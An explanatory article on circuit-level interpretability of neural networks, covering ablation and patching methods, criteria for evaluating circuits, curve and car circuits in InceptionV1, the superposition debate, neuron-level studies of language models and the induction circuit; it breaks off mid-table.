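# Circuits as Subgraphs of Neural Networks: What Algorithmic Interpretation Asks and How Circuits Combine

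## What algorithmic interpretation asks and what a circuit is

Algorithmic interpretation is the study of the operations a trained neural network performs, the part each plays in the network's behaviour, and the algorithm they form together. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good outputs on a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the steps that lead from input to output. Anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate value, but the record of a single run is a list of millions or billions of multiplications and additions, and reading it reveals almost nothing about what the network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that includes algorithmic interpretation, look for a shorter description that is still true of the network. They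 usually describe the network in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out an identifiable operation and can join with other circuits to form a larger one.

### Three questions and three levels

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, define algorithmic interpretation by three questions: what operations a network implicitly performs on its internal representations, what role those operations play in its observed behaviour, and what algorithm the operations implement when taken together.

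Davies and Khakzar distinguish algorithmic interpretation from semantic interpretation, which studies the properties a network represents internally and uses. For example, to find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "noun" or "verb" from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that those values contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Davies and Khakzar call this perhaps the most important worry about the method, and some researchers address it by altering the representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Even then, the finding concerns what the network represents, whereas algorithmic interpretation studies how the network computes one representation from another.

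Both kinds of work fit into a scheme that cognitive scientists took from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The level of computational theory covers the system's goal, described as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The level of implementation covers how a physical or software medium carries all this out. Semantic interpretation addresses the representations at the middle level, and algorithmic interpretation addresses the algorithms. Davies and Khakzar point out that without interpretation, one can describe that level only trivially, by calling the network's vectors its representations and the whole computation from input to output its algorithm.

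### A network that finds the largest of three numbers

A very small network makes the three questions concrete. Its one nonlinear ingredient is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. With a single ReLU, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger, the ReLU outputs a − b, and adding that to b gives a. If b is larger, the ReLU outputs zero, so the sum is b. A second copy of this arrangement can compare the result, m, with a third number, c. The outputs of the first and second ReLU units are called u and v. The table shows how the network processes two inputs, first without interference and then with three kinds of interference at u.

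| Quantity | Input (3, 5, 4) | Input (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| u = ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 2 |
| m = b + u | 5 | 7 |
| v = ReLU(m − c) | 1 | 3 |
| Output = c + v | 5 | 7 |
| Output with u set to zero | 5 | 5 |
| Output with u set to its average, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Output with u taken from the other input | 7 | 5 |

The network subtracts, replaces negative values with zero, and adds, doing each twice. Together these operations compute a running maximum, which compares the largest number so far with the next one and keeps the larger. In Marr's terms, the computational theory is "return the largest of three numbers", the algorithm is the running maximum, and the implementation is two ReLU units with weights of +1 and −1. A different network could compare b with c first, then compare the larger with a. It would follow a different procedure but give the same output on every input, so testing inputs and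 outputs could not distinguish the two networks.

Answering the remaining question, what role each operation plays, requires intervening on the network. In an ablation (or knockout), the researcher replaces a part's output with a fixed value and sees what changes. Setting u to zero changes the output for (7, 5, 4) from the correct 7 to 5. It changes nothing for (3, 5, 4), because u was already zero. A part's role therefore depends on which inputs are considered. A researcher would call u essential after testing only inputs like (7, 5, 4), but idle after testing only inputs like (3, 5, 4).

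It also depends on the replacement value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object to zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 small chooses a name to complete a sentence. They argue that zero is arbitrary because later parts of a network may rely on a unit's average output as a kind of constant. They instead substitute the average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The average of u over the two inputs in the table is 1, and substituting it gives an output of 6 both times. Now u appears to matter even for (3, 5, 4), where it had contributed nothing. Mean ablation removes the unit's information about which input the network has received, rather than removing its contribution as zero ablation does.

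Activation patching replaces a part's output with the value the same part has on a different input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect as a chosen measure of the output before the swap minus its value after. Moving u = 2 from the run on (7, 5, 4) into the run on (3, 5, 4) raises the output from 5 to 7, an effect of −2. The reverse swap lowers the output from 7 to 5.

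Path patching narrows the swap to a single connection. In the small network, b reaches m by two routes, directly and through u. Suppose b changes from 5 to 6 on the input (7, 5, 4). If the change travels along both routes, m stays at 7, because u falls by as much as b rises. If it travels only along the direct route, m becomes 8, which is larger than any of the inputs. The two effects cancel when a is larger than b, so patching b as a whole would show no effect on m.

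### The circuit as a subgraph

A neural network can be drawn as a computational graph G = (N, E), in which the nodes N compute values and the edges E carry those values forward to other nodes, with no loops. A circuit is a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C), with N_C ⊆ N and E_C ⊆ E. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give this definition in *Unboxing the Black Box* and add that the subgraph must capture a coherent computational process. Without that requirement, any subgraph of the network would count as a circuit.

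Authors differ on what the subgraph must do. Wang and colleagues require that it be responsible for some behaviour, whereas Davies and Khakzar require that it implement an operation or an algorithm. The nodes a, b, u and m in the small network form a circuit in the latter sense because they compute max(a, b), although that number need not appear in the output. An end-to-end circuit runs all the way from input to output, and so accounts for a behaviour.

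In practice, researchers often write a circuit as a mask, a list with a one for every node in the circuit and a zero for every other node. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses the mask m to define running a circuit by itself. Each node takes the value m·z + (1 − m)·z̃, where z is its normal value and z̃ its ablation value. Nodes outside the circuit therefore stay in the network with their outputs frozen at their ablation values, and a circuit's performance always includes the effect of those frozen values.

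A mask is also specific to a set of inputs. Barez and colleagues distinguish finding a circuit for one prompt from finding a circuit for a whole capability, represented by a dataset of examples. A circuit for the single input (3, 5, 4) can leave out u, but a circuit for a dataset that also contains (7, 5, 4) must include u.

### The parts of a transformer

Most circuits in the current literature come from transformers, the architecture of modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output back in, so that the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. If h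 stands for the stream, a layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. From the residual stream, it computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much attention each position gets. The head then takes a mixture of the residual stream at those positions, weighted by attention, transforms it with its own matrices, and copies the result to the current position. Separate weights determine which positions a head attends to and what information it moves.

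The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a long list of neuron values, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. The formula b + ReLU(a − b) has the same structure, since b passes through unchanged and a neuron adds a correction to it.

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the same sum, so a later part can read the output of any earlier one. The graph therefore has edges between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

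### What counts as a node

The definition of a circuit does not specify what the nodes are. Davies and Khakzar list this choice of grain, the size of the smallest part treated as a unit, among the assumptions of all circuit research. The resulting circuit cannot show operations below the chosen grain or in parts that the graph omits.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, introduced circuits in this sense. Its nodes are single neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons in a layer), and its edges are the weights between adjacent layers. These weights are fixed numbers that one can read without running the network. They are hard to interpret, though, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands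 for 25 relations that nobody can separate by looking at the weight. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Work on language models used coarser nodes. Wang and colleagues took attention heads as nodes and let edges stand for information flow through the residual stream. This allowed them to give an end-to-end account of a sentence-completion task, but it left the MLPs unexamined. In their ablations, the model still performed the task well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but it could not perform the task when they knocked out all of them together. The MLPs therefore contribute something that a graph of heads alone cannot show. Elhage and colleagues had studied small transformers without any MLPs, and they named this omission as a major weakness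 of their work.

A third choice is to use features, the properties represented in the activations, as the nodes. Researchers find candidate features by training an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a related approach, they replace the MLP with a trained substitute that has easier-to-label internal units, and trace the circuit through the substitute. The labels help human readers a great deal, but the substitute only approximates the MLP, as Barez and colleagues note, so a circuit traced through it may cover only part of what the MLP does.

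The most recent approach uses parts of the weights as nodes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, and looks for a split in which any given input needs only a few pieces. In the small network, for example, the first ReLU is off on (3, 5, 4), so the weights leading into it have no effect further on and should be removable for that input. The pieces add up to the network's own weights, which avoids the mismatch between model and substitute, and a piece can span more than one attention head. However, each piece lies within a single weight matrix, so an operation spread over several matrices appears as one node only after its pieces are grouped.

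A circuit made of smaller nodes is not always better, because it can vary more from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models at two levels of detail. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were MLP neurons. For each prompt, they kept the top tenth of nodes by estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes kept in at least half of the prompts. Under their main scoring method, the task circuit covered 88.6 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons.

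The order reverses when the test is whether a circuit is specific to its task. For circuits of heads and blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, compared with 29.4 points more for circuits of neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

One reading is that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate a task and neurons too fine to characterise it. Another, which Li and Subramani also consider, is that models reuse general machinery across tasks, so the overlap reflects the network itself rather than a poor choice of grain. The scoring method also matters. At the coarser grain, two standard methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), while circuits for two different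 tasks under one method overlapped by 0.56. Neurons also remain a plausible unit of analysis, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

Davies and Khakzar identify a second assumption, that each smallest part performs only one operation. Polysemantic neurons make this doubtful for small parts, while larger parts are hard to localise precisely and may contain redundant elements. Ablation and patching only partly resolve the doubt, because they can show that a part is involved in a behaviour but not whether other parts would have had a similar effect. In some cases, knocking out randomly chosen circuits has done about as much damage as knocking out the proposed one.

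### Faithfulness, minimality and completeness

Researchers commonly evaluate a proposed circuit with three tests, which Wang and colleagues formulated as a set. Let F be the average score on a task, M the full network, and C the circuit, which is run with everything outside it ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour, and they measure it by |F(M) − F(C)|, where a smaller value means a more faithful circuit. For example, a proposed circuit for the small network might leave out u, with the network's output as the score. The full network outputs 5 and 7 on the two inputs, an average of 6. With u set to zero, the circuit outputs 5 and 5, so the gap is 1. With u set to its average, the circuit outputs 6 and 6, so the gap is zero even though both outputs are wrong. The errors cancel because the scores are averaged before they are compared. Mondorf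 and colleagues compare the two sets of output probabilities directly, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

A circuit is minimal if it has no parts that the behaviour does not need. A circuit that includes u is not minimal on (3, 5, 4) alone, but it may be once (7, 5, 4) is added. Testing for minimality by removing one node at a time fails when the network contains backups, so Wang and colleagues count a node n as needed if there is some set K of other nodes such that removing n makes a large difference once K has been removed.

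Completeness requires the circuit to include every part the network uses for the behaviour, including backups. Suppose the small network has a spare unit u′ that also computes ReLU(a − b), and m is b plus the larger of u and u′. On (7, 5, 4), a circuit with u but not u′ is perfectly faithful. If u is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit's output drops to 5, while the network still outputs 7 because it has u′. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| must stay small for every subset K of the circuit. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so researchers can only sample them for any sizeable circuit.

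*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to how a receiver combines inputs from several parts. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes a share. The units u and u′ form an OR gate. If we start from the run on (7, 5, 4) and patch in the value of u from (3, 5, 4), the output doesn't change, because u′ is enough on its own. The same holds if we patch only u′. If we start from (3, 5, 4) instead, patching in either unit's value from (7, 5, 4) changes the output to 7.

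Patching corrupted values into a normal run therefore misses backups that patching normal values into a corrupted run will find. The second procedure misses inputs to AND gates that the first will find. Chen and colleagues report that most discovery methods use the first procedure. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size is also likely to keep one branch of an OR gate and discard the rest.

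### Four ways of combining circuits

When researchers write that circuits combine, they may mean any of four things.

Circuits combine in series when the output of one is the input to another. In the small network, for example, m is the output of the first half and the input to the second. Olah and colleagues describe such a chain in an image-recognition network, where crude curve detectors feed better ones, which feed detectors for complex shapes.

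Circuits combine in parallel when their outputs add together. In max(a, b), the direct route from b and the route through the ReLU are parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs can be written as a sum of end-to-end paths, which researchers can study separately. One path goes straight from the current token to the prediction, and one goes through each attention head. Parallel paths do not necessarily have independent effects. In max(a, b), both routes depend on b, and when a is larger, their responses to a change in b cancel.

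In nesting, one circuit serves as a part of a larger one. For example, a diagram of the running maximum might show two boxes marked "max" without their internal parts. The boxes are in series, and each is nested in the whole circuit. A nested circuit can have a different function from its usual one. Wang and colleagues found induction heads, which ordinarily help continue a repeated sequence, inside the larger circuit for choosing a name, where their output signals a position.

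The fourth way is union, which researchers perform on masks. They keep every part that belongs to either of two circuits, ablate the rest and run the result. Mondorf and colleagues use set operations like this one to combine circuits for string editing, and *CircuitTree* (2026) extends the union to many speech-sound circuits, which it arranges in a hierarchy. In the max(a, b) example with a = 7, b = 5 and ablated parts set to zero, a mask that keeps only the direct route from b gives 5, a mask that keeps only the route through the ReLU gives 2, and their union gives 7. This union is useful because the network already adds the two routes. Any two masks have a union, even if their circuits are not connected, so a claim that the union performs a new task needs a test of faithfulness on that task.

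## A car detector built from window, body and wheel neurons

Some of the first circuits that researchers read in detail come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Olah and colleagues read these circuits of neurons from the network's weights and made three claims about neural networks, all of which they called speculative. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the claim about circuits is right, a researcher who understands the features can read an algorithm directly from the weights.

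### How to read a weight

Each neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a ReLU. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies a copy of each neuron at every position in the image, and each copy receives input only from a small window around its position. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, often 5 × 5, with one weight for each position in the window. If x_k(p) is the output of earlier neuron k at position p, the later neuron outputs

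y = ReLU(bias + Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) · x_k(p)).

Where w_k(p) is positive, activity in neuron k at that position excites the later neuron, and where it is negative, the activity inhibits it. Someone who knows what both neurons respond to can check whether the grid makes sense as a step from one to the other. Many of these connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues simplified by multiplying the two sets of weights into a single grid, which ignores a ReLU.

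### Curves made from smaller curves

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are strongly positive along a curve and slightly negative or zero around it. The later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along this arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so their activity inhibits the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation, a symmetry that Olah and colleagues call equivariance, so explaining one neuron largely explains the others.

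Comparing layers shows the effect of these steps. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found curve neurons in four successive layers. Those in layer 3a respond strongly to their preferred curves and weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The neurons in 3b lack the weak response, as one would expect if opposing curves inhibit them. Their outputs feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in the next layer.

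Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to images optimised to maximise their activation, to photographs, to drawn curves, and to gradually rotated photographs. The other three concern circuits: the incoming weights form a plausible curve-detection algorithm, the later neurons that use the output would need information about curves, and a hand-written replacement behaves similarly.

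*Curve Detectors* examines one neuron, 3b:379, in the most detail. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The sample included a fixed number of images from each range of activation. The groups' activations separated clearly, and some drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

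Weak activations are harder to interpret. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and strong activations are so rare that most of the images Cammarata classed as curves produced weak activations or none. When the researchers weighted activations by their size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's expected output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and further analysis revealed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, some of the remaining 45 per cent could have other causes. Tiny changes in a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, which simple matching along an arc does not explain.

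The hand-written replacement tests the algorithm more directly. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers built a new network using the core ideas they had read from the trained one. The new network has about 50,000 parameters, and a small program filled in the weights of its hundreds of neurons over five layers. Edge filters feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. The researchers compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones but tolerated changes in colour and texture less well.

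If the researchers' description had left out an essential step, a network built from it should have failed to detect curves. The result therefore shows that the algorithm is sufficient for the basic task, but the trained network may also do other things. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Windows above, wheels below

The same method works for larger objects. A neuron in layer 4c responds to cars, and its main inputs from the previous layer are detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of its field of view and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. Car bodies excite it, especially towards the bottom.

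A simple example with made-up weights shows the effect of the inhibition. Suppose the grid has only two positions, top and bottom, and the bias is zero. The weights at the top and bottom are +2 and −2 for windows, 0 and +1 for car bodies, and −2 and +2 for wheels. An upright car, with windows at the top and a body and wheels at the bottom, gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car gives −2 + 0 − 2 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. The front of a building, with windows at both positions, gives 2 − 2 = 0, but it would give 2 without the negative weights. The neuron therefore responds to how car parts are arranged rather than just counting them.

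The car neuron also shows how circuits nest in a vision network. Its formula has one term for wheels, but the wheel detector is itself the output of a circuit, whose inputs have their own circuits. Once researchers are confident of what a neuron detects, they can treat everything that leads to it as one named part. The car circuit then has four nodes, although the whole computation back to the pixels has far more. The name must be accurate, because if the "wheel" neuron also responded to something unrelated, the description of every circuit that used it would contain the same error.

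A circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1 combines its parts differently. It has two mirrored pathways that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, and both then excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". Unlike with a union of masks, the network itself performs this parallel combination. The mutual inhibition also makes the circuit resemble an exclusive or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result supports the pathway's proposed role with evidence that its weights alone could not provide.

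Inhibition between pathways may also explain a result from pruning, in which researchers remove connections and test what remains. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, circuits for visual categories needed a median of 5.0 per cent of connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score. With 13.3 per cent, the median score peaked at 188 per cent of the unpruned network's. The researchers suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to settle competition between pathways. Circuits for different categories shared from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their parts, so a category does not necessarily have its own separate circuit.

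### The car feature among dog neurons

The circuit's most influential finding concerns what happens after the car neuron. In the next layer, its output went to a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected a purer car detector. They called this superposition and argued that it saves neurons. Photographs seldom show a car and a dog together, so which of the two was present could be recovered in a later layer from the overall pattern. A great deal of this sharing is possible because an n-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, though only n exactly perpendicular ones.

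Their essay also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they rejected the idea that the neuron detects something all three have in common.

The two findings are easy to confuse, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without the network using superposition. If superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong nodes for a circuit, as well as being ambiguous to label. A car feature spread over twelve dog neurons would need one node for the combination of neurons, and the weights of any one neuron would mix its role in detecting cars with its role in detecting dogs.

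Many researchers therefore used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons as the nodes in their circuits. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers, including its curve detectors, and found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. The case for replacing neurons looked even stronger in language models. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

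### Cammarata's re-examination

Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he objects that no later neuron reads the combination. The original argument needed a later layer to recover the car feature from the dog neurons. Without such a layer, the connections show that car detection influences dog neurons, but not that the network stores a car feature across them. Cammarata attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation and composition. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

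The essay's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, and says weak tools made the layer look worse than it was. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of its last-layer neurons easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features into the same neurons, a better architecture of the same size should not have separated them so completely.

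He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This differs from the superposition account, on which smaller networks should pack more unrelated features into each neuron.

Where a neuron still seems to have unrelated meanings, Cammarata often finds a chain of related ones. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. It matters for circuits because researchers can study the history that links these meanings, whereas superposition would group them arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, his group estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's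 positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single function.

Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes objections from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

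Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher can name what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how the model produces an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The news report also says that Cammarata traced the neuron for cats and cars to a V shape that both contain. This contradicts what he and his co-authors concluded in 2020. A V shape might explain the neuron's response to cat faces and car fronts, but less obviously its response to cat legs.

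### Neurons in a large language model

The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. On each run, they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

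This is evidence that most of the active experts' neurons contribute little for any given token, which should make circuits smaller. It does not identify a circuit, because the surviving neurons differ from token to token and a list of them contains nodes without edges. Loss is also an average over text, so a small rise could hide a large failure on an uncommon task.

The percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

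The reply then applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number matters more than the share when writing down an algorithm, because each neuron kept is another node to explain.

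Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. One neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Using such descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description as loose as "text about inequality" might separate the right passages from random ones without identifying the exact trigger. Even a perfect prediction of when a neuron fires would belong to semantic interpretation, because it doesn't show what the network computes from the neuron's output.

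A second test comes closer to the algorithm by testing a neuron's description through its effect on the rest of the network. The researchers used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or a dominant one. A Colorado neuron, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Defining a neuron by its modes is closer to how Olah and colleagues read the car neuron, because a mode includes the neuron's connections as well as what activates it.

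A neuron's contribution to the output can be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the same thing in both cases, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

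Even if neurons were easy to interpret, the connections between them might not be. In InceptionV1, the weights that Olah and colleagues read link neighbouring layers, but neurons in different layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that this crowding creates interference weights, which look meaningful but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, two units may have a large weight between them even though they are never active together.

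Turner and colleagues also hold that neurons are polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, disagrees about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On her view, a researcher could misread a circuit's edges even when the labels on its nodes are reliable.

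Interventions on specific tasks can help show which connections matter. Arora and colleagues found that some of the apparent disadvantage of neurons arose because earlier researchers had measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, matching the performance of learned features. For questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, they identified small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to the state. Changing the activity of those neurons changed the model's answer.

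## Continuing a repeated sequence with two attention heads

Circuits in InceptionV1 consist of neurons joined by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention heads connect different positions depending on the input. The best-known circuit made of attention heads is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" the first time. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out its algorithm from the weights.

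### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q and W_K turn the residual stream into queries and keys, W_V turns it into the values that the head will move, and W_O writes the result back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that these matrices only ever act in pairs. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, then

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and

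output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The score measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1, which form the head's attention pattern. W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there.

In the first layer, the stream contains only token embeddings. These are vectors W_E t, where t is a list with a one for the token in question and zeros elsewhere. The matrix that produces the next-token scores, or logits, is W_U. Multiplying everything out gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

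QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, and OV circuit = W_U W_OV W_E.

Each entry in the QK circuit measures how strongly one token attends to another, and each entry in the OV circuit measures how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit is a table of about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers can look up any entry but cannot read them all.

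Separating where a head attends from what it outputs can cause errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit receives only "keep", so the head must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models and could predict them from the tables.

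### Paths through two layers

Substituting the first layer's equation into the second and multiplying out the brackets turns the logits at position i into a sum of three kinds of path:

- W_U W_E t_i, the direct path from the current token to the prediction.
- Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j, one path for each head h in either layer.
- Σ_j (A^h A^g)_ij W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E t_j, one path for each pair of a first-layer head g and a second-layer head h.

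With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. If a researcher records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, each path is a linear function of the tokens.

The patterns themselves are not fixed, however, because the second layer computes its queries and keys from the first layer's results. Let e be a token's embedding and o the first layer's output at the same position. The attention score of a second-layer head is then

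(e_i + o_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + o_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + o_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK o_j + o_iᵀ W_QK o_j.

The first term compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. In the second term, the earlier head has changed the query; in the third, the key; and in the fourth, both. The earlier head can also change the later head's values, which affects what the later head copies but not where it attends. Elhage and colleagues call these changes to queries, keys and values Q-, K- and V-composition.

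| Type | What the earlier head g changes in the later head h | Matrix product | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | What the current position searches for | (W_QK^h)ᵀ W_OV^g | ‖(W_QK^h)ᵀ W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖) |
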